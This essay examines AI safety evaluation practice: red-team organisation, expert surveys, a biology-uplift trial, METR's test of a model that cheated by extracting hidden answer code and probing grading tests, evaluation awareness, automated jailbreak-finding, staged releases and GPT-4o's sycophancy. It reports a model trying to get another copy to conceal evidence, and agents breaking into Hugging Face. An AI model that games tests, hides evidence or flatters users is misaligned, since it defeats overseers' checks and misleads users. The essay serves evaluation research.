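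Another interviewee said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Elsewhere, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern needs some courage to tell a senior engineer that the product isn't ready, and these organisations gave their testers little reason to do so.

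Some teams had a clear measure, but it was too narrow. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. He wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people divided a similar list among themselves and discussed only the words on it. Such a list gives everyone the same test, which AI developers often lack, but it would miss other failures, such as a chatbot inventing a flood warning that contains none of the listed words.

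One engineer at an online retailer said that the safest company would sacrifice customer experience and the least compliant one would attract the regulator, so hers would "aim to be the second least" compliant. If several companies follow this strategy, each can keep lowering its standards as long as another company is worse. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than a careless competitor's has a similar weakness, because the competitor's safeguards may be very poor.

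The team behind an AI therapy product had a better experience. Psychologists had helped design the product to include standard questionnaires, which worked well when a person gave them but confused or annoyed users when an AI did. The team shortened the questionnaires. When a test user seemed distressed, it arranged for a counsellor to step in. The team learned something from users that its experts had not predicted, and could act on it without redesigning the system or embarrassing anyone senior.

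Ren and colleagues recruited their 17 participants through social networks and personal referrals. Five were university researchers, and more than half of all participants had under a year's experience, so the study can't show how often Chinese companies suppress findings, let alone companies elsewhere. But established red teams have doubts too. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes work at Microsoft, acknowledges many open questions about how to red-team and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts work.

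### The people researchers can't reach

Interviews with volunteers could make companies look better or worse than they are. Someone who agrees to talk about fairness probably cares about it more than the average engineer, and may work for an employer with nothing to hide. But frustrated employees also have a reason to volunteer. Without knowing who declined, researchers can't tell which effect is larger.

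Confidentiality limits direct observation, which would provide some of the best evidence. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews, partly because companies do much of their red-teaming in confidential settings. Someone describing a test from memory may leave out the argument that decided it, or may never have heard it because managers discussed it privately. Only three papers in Deng and colleagues' review used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes people at work and asks questions as they go.

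Studies that follow one team over several launches are also scarce. They could show whether a team still follows a new rule when the first serious deadline arrives, which a single interview can't. Vaast's second round of interviews helps, but the rounds were three years apart, and she asked people about their experience rather than observing their decisions.

Most of the 161 papers concern older kinds of machine learning, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Findings about understaffed fairness teams may apply there, but those companies have much larger safety budgets and face different pressures. The public still learns about the people who write and apply safety frameworks mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

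### What experts agreed on in 2023

Surveys of experts cover these companies more directly, though the questions are about what companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 people (55.4%) replied, taking a median of 11 minutes.

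Respondents rated each of the 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average across all practices was 1.39, and none had a negative average.

| What AI companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 |
| Restrict unsafe uses | 1.8 |
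| Conduct red-teaming | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Treat internal use of a model much like external release | 1.0 |
| Allow scrutiny by other AI companies | 0.7 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before release | 0.4 |

For each of the first five practices, all but one of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed at least somewhat. Only 16.2% disagreed with the most disputed practice, avoiding large jumps in capability. About a quarter answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, an organisation-wide system for handling risk. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents didn't know what the term meant. This unfamiliarity may help explain why companies' frameworks later scored so badly on risk management by the standards of older industries.

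The ratings reflect expert opinion in the spring of 2023, before any company had published a safety framework, and some look mistaken in hindsight. For example, experts were fairly lukewarm about treating internal use like external release. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal use of models with tools only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in 2026.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a later survey of 76 experts, whose fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. They judged how effective and technically feasible each measure would be, and explained their views. These are better questions than whether companies should do something. The wider range of fields also makes it less likely that the experts all got their opinions from the same colleagues. They considered several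 measures both effective and feasible. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show whether expert opinion has changed.

### Why agreement is not proof

Almost everyone can support red-teaming because the word can mean so many things. The managers of the weather project commissioned red-teaming, so they followed the experts' recommendation until they stopped the test. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their abstract wording probably increased agreement. They consider it useful because it identifies practices that others can make specific. That seems fair, but most of the difficult choices come when people work out those specifics. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that people in the field didn't agree on what red-teaming involves, and warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to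 "security theater".

The 51 experts' ratings also weren't independent of each other. Many of the experts had read the same papers, and about half worked at AI companies, whose existing practices were the source of some of the survey's statements. Company employees gave higher ratings overall than academics, 1.54 against 1.16. They may have understood the practices better, or they may have approved of what their employers were already doing. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. There had also been no catastrophes to prevent, so few of the experts could have seen a practice prevent one.

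Developers routinely check for fairness by comparing a model's performance across groups, but this widely accepted practice can also mislead them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), from researchers at Google and two American universities, shows that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately reflect real differences between groups. Suppose a model detects 90% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a group where 50 of 100 people are ill, it flags 45 of them and 5 healthy people, so 90% of its warnings are right. In a group where only 10 of 100 are ill, it flags 9 of them and 9 healthy people, so only half its warnings are right. The model has the same error rates in both groups, and the difference in reliability comes entirely from how common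 the disease is. A developer who adjusted the model until its warnings were equally reliable in both groups could miss more sick people in the second.

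## Experiments on whether safety evaluations measure what they claim

A developer can rely on an evaluation if it tests the ability that matters for the harm and the testers get the model's best performance. The score should also stay about the same under reasonable changes to the scoring, and it should predict what happens when people use the model. Many evaluations meet only some of these conditions. For example, a multiple-choice biology test may give nearly the same score every time, but a high score doesn't establish that the model could help a beginner in a laboratory.

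### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that last step directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

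Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with materials that can't cause disease, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

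Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with models were also more likely to get that far. Someone who gets ahead early will probably still be ahead later, so these 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent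 results would be.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that someone with access to language models would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The researchers put the chance of any benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered, but it uses much more of the data.

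### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the central tasks, and they recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. Far fewer participants succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

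The trial also shows why question sets can overstate the practical danger. Experts write the questions, often in technical language, but novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. During the trial, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those who had them became less convinced.

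The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly and never had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home or ask an expert. The trial therefore measures help with laboratory skills, and a developer needs further evidence to estimate the chance that someone completes a weapon.

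When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said it had supported a trial but did not name it. This is probably that trial. Hong and colleagues published six days before the rewrite, and their results fit well with the ambiguity Anthropic described. They received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, and they thank four Anthropic employees for help with the design and operations. They also thank staff at five other AI developers, so Anthropic was at most one supporter among several.

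### The cost of a slow test

Participants began work on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published on 18 February 2026, almost eight months later. Suppose that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. Eight months is then two doublings:

2^(8/4) = 4

By the time the results were public, the newest models could have been completing tasks four times as long as models could complete when the experiment began. Task length mainly measures ability at software work, so models' ability to help with biology may have improved faster or slower.

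Participants gained access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left in the trial and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the result covers a changing set of models, mostly the older ones.

The laboratory work took two of the eight months. If researchers could publish one month after the last session, the delay would be three months, and task length would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. Speeding up the analysis would therefore help more than shortening the trial, which would also give participants less time to succeed.

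### How much the testers draw out

Some participants in the trial used the models constantly and others hardly at all. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells might have led to better advice. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped. Participants may have needed better training than the four hours everyone received.

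A trial meant to measure the threat from ordinary novices should include their clumsy use of the model, because it is part of that threat. If a developer wants to know the worst that anyone could do with the model, the same result is probably too low. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that newer tools built for biologists make fewer errors with genetic sequences.

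The gap between what testers observe and what a model can do is known as an elicitation gap, and it can be large. Suppose that a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will usually record a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

An attacker who can try ten times and recognise the successful attempt succeeds 89% of the time. Some of the tests that Anthropic reviewed in 2024 lacked basic techniques, including keeping the best of many attempts. How much this technique matters varies by subject. A hacker can usually see at once whether a program works, but a novice with ten DNA sequences may have no way to tell which one is right.

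### One model, three very different scores

Coding tests avoid many of these problems because a computer can check the answers quickly. Their scores can still depend heavily on a single scoring decision, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

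GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted work in progress containing code meant to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it.

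| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a problem. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can make the score too low. Counting them as successes rewards the model for finding a bug, which may be much easier than doing the work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

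The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. A developer with a threshold anywhere between 12 and 270 hours could place this model above or below it by changing only the scoring rule.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, and that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This seems reasonable when a measurement has failed, but one purpose of an evaluation is to detect a model that departs from the trend, and testers can't do that by relying on the trend.

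Testers found these flaws because the model exploited them and somebody examined how it got its answers, which a final score alone would not have shown. Weaker models may have taken the same tests without finding the flaws, so a test that worked for one generation may fail for the next. Cheating rates also depend on how the instructions are worded, and METR thinks its own prompts may have influenced the rates.

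### When a model recognises the test

Most safety tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it will in use. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better, or hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. This problem is usually called evaluation awareness. It can arise without any elaborate plan by the model, because training can reward good behaviour in situations that look like tests and leave behaviour elsewhere less certain.

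Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will see the behaviour in

0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

of their trials, a tenth of the true rate. Running more of the same tests gives them a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The rule of three fails in a similar way. After 3,000 clean trials a developer might claim a failure rate below 0.1%, but only about 300 of those trials would be informative, and they support a limit of about 1%.

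METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which makes such reasoning about tests easier to find. Signs that a model recognises a test are a reason to distrust a result that shows no problems. To correct the result, though, testers would have to know how often that recognition changed what the model did, for example by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work.

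The model's cheating was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had noticed and shared other incidents from inside the company, so METR thought that more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light as well. It credited OpenAI partly for not training the model against its own chain of thought, because such training could teach it to conceal its intentions. If the next model cheats much less, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding detection, and METR said it could become more worried in that case. In some of the incidents, the model had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

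METR doesn't think a conventional test before release can show whether safety evaluations measure what they claim, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Developers can compare tests with logs of real use, or try to make tests look more like real work. Realistic tests are risky because they need tools and connections that a model might use to escape the test environment, as OpenAI discovered that July.

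Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour because they are too short. In a paper published in November 2026, Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can rephrase a refused request many times or change the context gradually. If a model refused 99% of harmful prompts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 versions of a request would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. A user who learns from each refusal may do considerably better.

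### Comparing an automated red team with people

Developers have the same difficulty when they test safeguards, since a filter may appear strong only because its attackers were weak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on the company's biology filters, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no single attack got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Later that year, Anthropic built an automated system to see whether it could find more than human red-teamers had.

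The system was Anthropic's attempt to meet its roadmap goal of outdoing the bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) states that matching the bounty would be enough and that the goal covered only jailbreaks of the chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The company was moderately confident that it would succeed by its deadline of 1 January 2027. It would judge the result in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

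Anthropic compared the new system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The company declared the goal complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system found weaknesses within 48 hours.

In November, Anthropic gave more detail about the system, which is built on Claude and now called Anvil. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. In one bounty, human testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more.

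In a separate test on leaks of a model's hidden reasoning, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak, while human experts had needed about 102,200. In cybersecurity, Anvil got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking 30 minutes to 3.5 hours.

These differences are so large that the human testers probably hadn't come close to finding the worst weaknesses. The automated system is also fast enough for a developer to repeat the test on every new version of a filter, which a seven-week bounty doesn't allow.

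However, Anthropic set the goal, chose the measure, built the system, ran the comparison and decided that it had passed. "More substantial in aggregate" leaves a lot to judgement. A severity score also doesn't measure everything a bounty provides. Hundreds of people may try a wider range of ideas than one system does, and an attacker needs only one idea that the system missed. A system built on Claude could share some of the blind spots of the models it tests. An outside team could check for these gaps by giving people and Anvil the same access and budget, then counting the kinds of weakness that only the people or only Anvil found.

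If Anvil found worse jailbreaks in almost every comparison, the filters already had those weaknesses while the company was relying on human testers. Finding them first is useful if the company fixes them, but meeting a goal for finding jailbreaks doesn't by itself show that the safeguards improved.

### When to repeat a test

A fixed testing schedule works poorly when models change quickly. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval between tests from three months to six. If the length of tasks that models can complete now doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 over the old interval and 2.8 over the new one. Developers also need to retest after events such as giving a model new tools, discovering a better way to prompt it or finding that it has cheated.

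Developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial for every model, but they could run one occasionally to check their faster tests. If they gave the same question sets to the models from the 2025 trial and to those from a later one, they could see whether novices succeeded more often with models that scored higher. They could also design trials to measure intermediate steps, which many more people reached than the final outcome. Hong and colleagues recommend this because it reveals effects that measuring only the final outcome can miss. Developers would still need an argument for why progress at an early step makes a completed weapon more likely.

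### When to act on an ambiguous result

The biology trial also shows why a threshold needs a number. Suppose a company had promised stricter safeguards for any model that tripled a novice's chance of success at a typical task. The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 would suggest that the models fell below that threshold. If the threshold had been a doubling, the same data could not have ruled out that the models met it. If it had been "significant help", people could have read the result either way.

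Absolute thresholds have a similar problem. In 2024, Karnofsky gave the example of a model that gives a novice more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The trial can't measure that chance. Even for the trial's much simpler tasks, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%.

A developer therefore has to decide in advance what it will do when the interval includes the threshold. One simple rule compares costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, *H* the expected harm if it has and the company does nothing, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth adopting when

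*p* × *H* > *C*

With invented figures of $1 billion for the harm and $10 million for a filter, the company should add the filter once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold. If the only adequate response were a pause costing $500 million, the probability would have to exceed 50%. The rule therefore favors acting early with cheap measures, and it explains why precaution gets harder to sustain as the required safeguards become more expensive. Its main weakness is that nobody can estimate the harm, *H*, well for a catastrophe.

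Biology filters now refuse far fewer harmless requests and use far less computing power than they did at first. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing power. An updated version raised refusals by 0.38% and needed a moderate amount of extra computing power. By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers had a system that refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of the classifier they compared it with. The two refusal figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the downward trend is clear. Some of the people refused will be students or vaccine researchers with good reasons for asking.

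Other precautions are still burdensome. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new requirements for safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour slow its releases. For a company in close competition, that delay can be a much heavier burden than running a filter.

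## What developers learn after release

Some problems appear only when people outside the company start using a model. Under iterative deployment, a developer releases a model in steps and uses what it learns from each step to decide the next. It might offer a new model to a few customers, watch how they use it, fix what goes wrong and then give more people access. If it finds a serious problem, it can restrict access again or withdraw the model.

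OpenAI released GPT-3, a text-generating model, in stages, starting with outside developers and researchers in June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company ran safety tests, opened a private trial, reviewed what customers planned to build, and capped how much text they could generate and how fast. It tested riskier uses with a few customers first, and dropped the waiting list only when it felt more confident that it could detect misuse and respond.

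OpenAI had prepared mainly for dangers such as political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, but many of them had other aims, such as advertising dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. The company had also limited the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. After a small pilot showed that the limit had little effect on violations, OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk and changed its approach.

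OpenAI could change course because it had not published GPT-3's weights. Staged release is much riskier when the last stage is publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, whereas research on social effects usually takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

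### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's first well-known attempt at staged release was with GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced that it would withhold the trained model for fear of malicious use and publish a much smaller version instead, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". That May, it adopted a plan to release larger versions one at a time.

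*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the stages. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. The last column shows how credible people found each version's text in a survey by Cornell University researchers.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
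|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the announcement had prompted it.

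Four research groups also studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on extremist writing and got them to produce propaganda for four ideologies. Cornell researchers found that the credibility of the model's text rose by 0.65 points between the second and third versions but by only 0.19 between the third and fourth. OpenAI gave the smaller increase as a reason to release the full model.

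OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but didn't consider this accurate enough to use alone. To see why, suppose 1% of a million posts come from a machine and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people, so only about 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

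Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals had the most resources to misuse the model and were the hardest to observe, so the search for misuse may have missed them. Even a complete search couldn't have shown whether delaying the release helped, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### What critics said about GPT-2

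Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought GPT-2 was nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Hugh Zhang argued more carefully in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He agreed with restricting access to destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but he thought deceptive ones lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as Photoshop did. He could accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

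Other critics doubted that OpenAI could control the timing at all. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no language-modelling experience had replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing. They published the replica before OpenAI released the original, partly because such models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

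MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported mixed opinions of OpenAI's staged release. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think it was particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but thought it might set a precedent. That seems about right. The delay gave researchers several months to study the model, but its usefulness depended on other groups choosing to wait too.

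OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with outsized caution because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had been closely involved in the release, disagreed. He said the launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had shared lessons at each step (Fortune, 2025). The 2019 documents support him because they describe using findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones.

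### A flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had made the model sycophantic (too eager to please). As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of the problem within days. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the first "relatively thin" but later compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

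The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how this had happened. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

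The combined model then did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared questions. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they had no test to support this, because none of the evaluations required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update despite good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

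The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a few days of exposure affected many people.

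### How approval can reward harm

A simple example shows how changes that look safe separately can cause trouble together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main measure and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the totals are

honest: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

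The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If two changes to training each added 25% to the weight on pleasing people, the honest answer would still score higher with either change alone but lower with both. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

The A/B test was also poor protection against this problem, because it relied on much the same signal as the training. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on all of these. The testers' impressions were more useful because the testers were comparing the model with OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

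OpenAI afterwards decided that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let interested users try some updates early. It had not announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

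Outsiders can check the announcements, but not whether a tester's doubts will stop the next launch. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if users tire of flattery, but someone who comes to depend on a chatbot could be satisfied with it for months while their life gets worse.

### People in distress

Harm to someone in distress can stay hidden much longer. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, at 29. Her mother said that Rottenberg's therapist had no idea she was suicidal. Months later, a friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, in which it acted as a therapist called Harry. Until then, her family hadn't known about the conversations, and a company monitoring them would have had no routine way to learn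 of her death. No one can tell from the record what would have happened without the chatbot, and she died before the April update.

In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus, though it already tested answers to questions about suicide. That September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), it set out a 120-day plan that included stronger protections for teenagers. It also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently.

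In October, OpenAI published estimates of how often these conversations occur. The Australian Psychological Society reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, but if 1% of the first group received one seriously harmful reply, 12,000 people would be affected every week.

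OpenAI also reported how often its models followed its rules in tests. The 2025 figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, and the 2026 figures from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

| Published | Subject of the test | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
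| October 2025 | Psychosis and related symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| October 2025 | Suicide | 77% | 91% |
| October 2026 | Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 86% | About 99% |

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Going by the suicide row, the share of bad answers fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 61%. OpenAI's internal figures for self-harm and suicide show a reduction of about 65%, while clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than from GPT-4o, according to the American television station KTNV. All of these are large improvements in the quality of the model's replies, but they don't show how many people came to less harm.

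Even if 99% of a model's replies are good, failures can add up over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being bad, someone who received 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one bad reply. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer people would encounter them, but those people would encounter more.

Independent researchers have found improvements too. Digital Trends describes a study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The research organisation Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's April rollback had only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the company has since retired the model. The Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide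 and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, some with models other than GPT-4o. These links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths. The Journal also counted at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o.

Other recent findings are less encouraging. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the nonprofit Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. Three days later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a failure in the system for warning families. A model's answers can improve while its alerts to parents fail, so developers need to test both.

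OpenAI has also widened what it measures. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test developed with more than 80 licensed experts, covering everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Most earlier evaluations concentrated on emergencies. Testing everyday situations matters because a chatbot that agrees with everything may harm users gradually, without any single reply that looks dangerous.

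### What companies can and cannot observe

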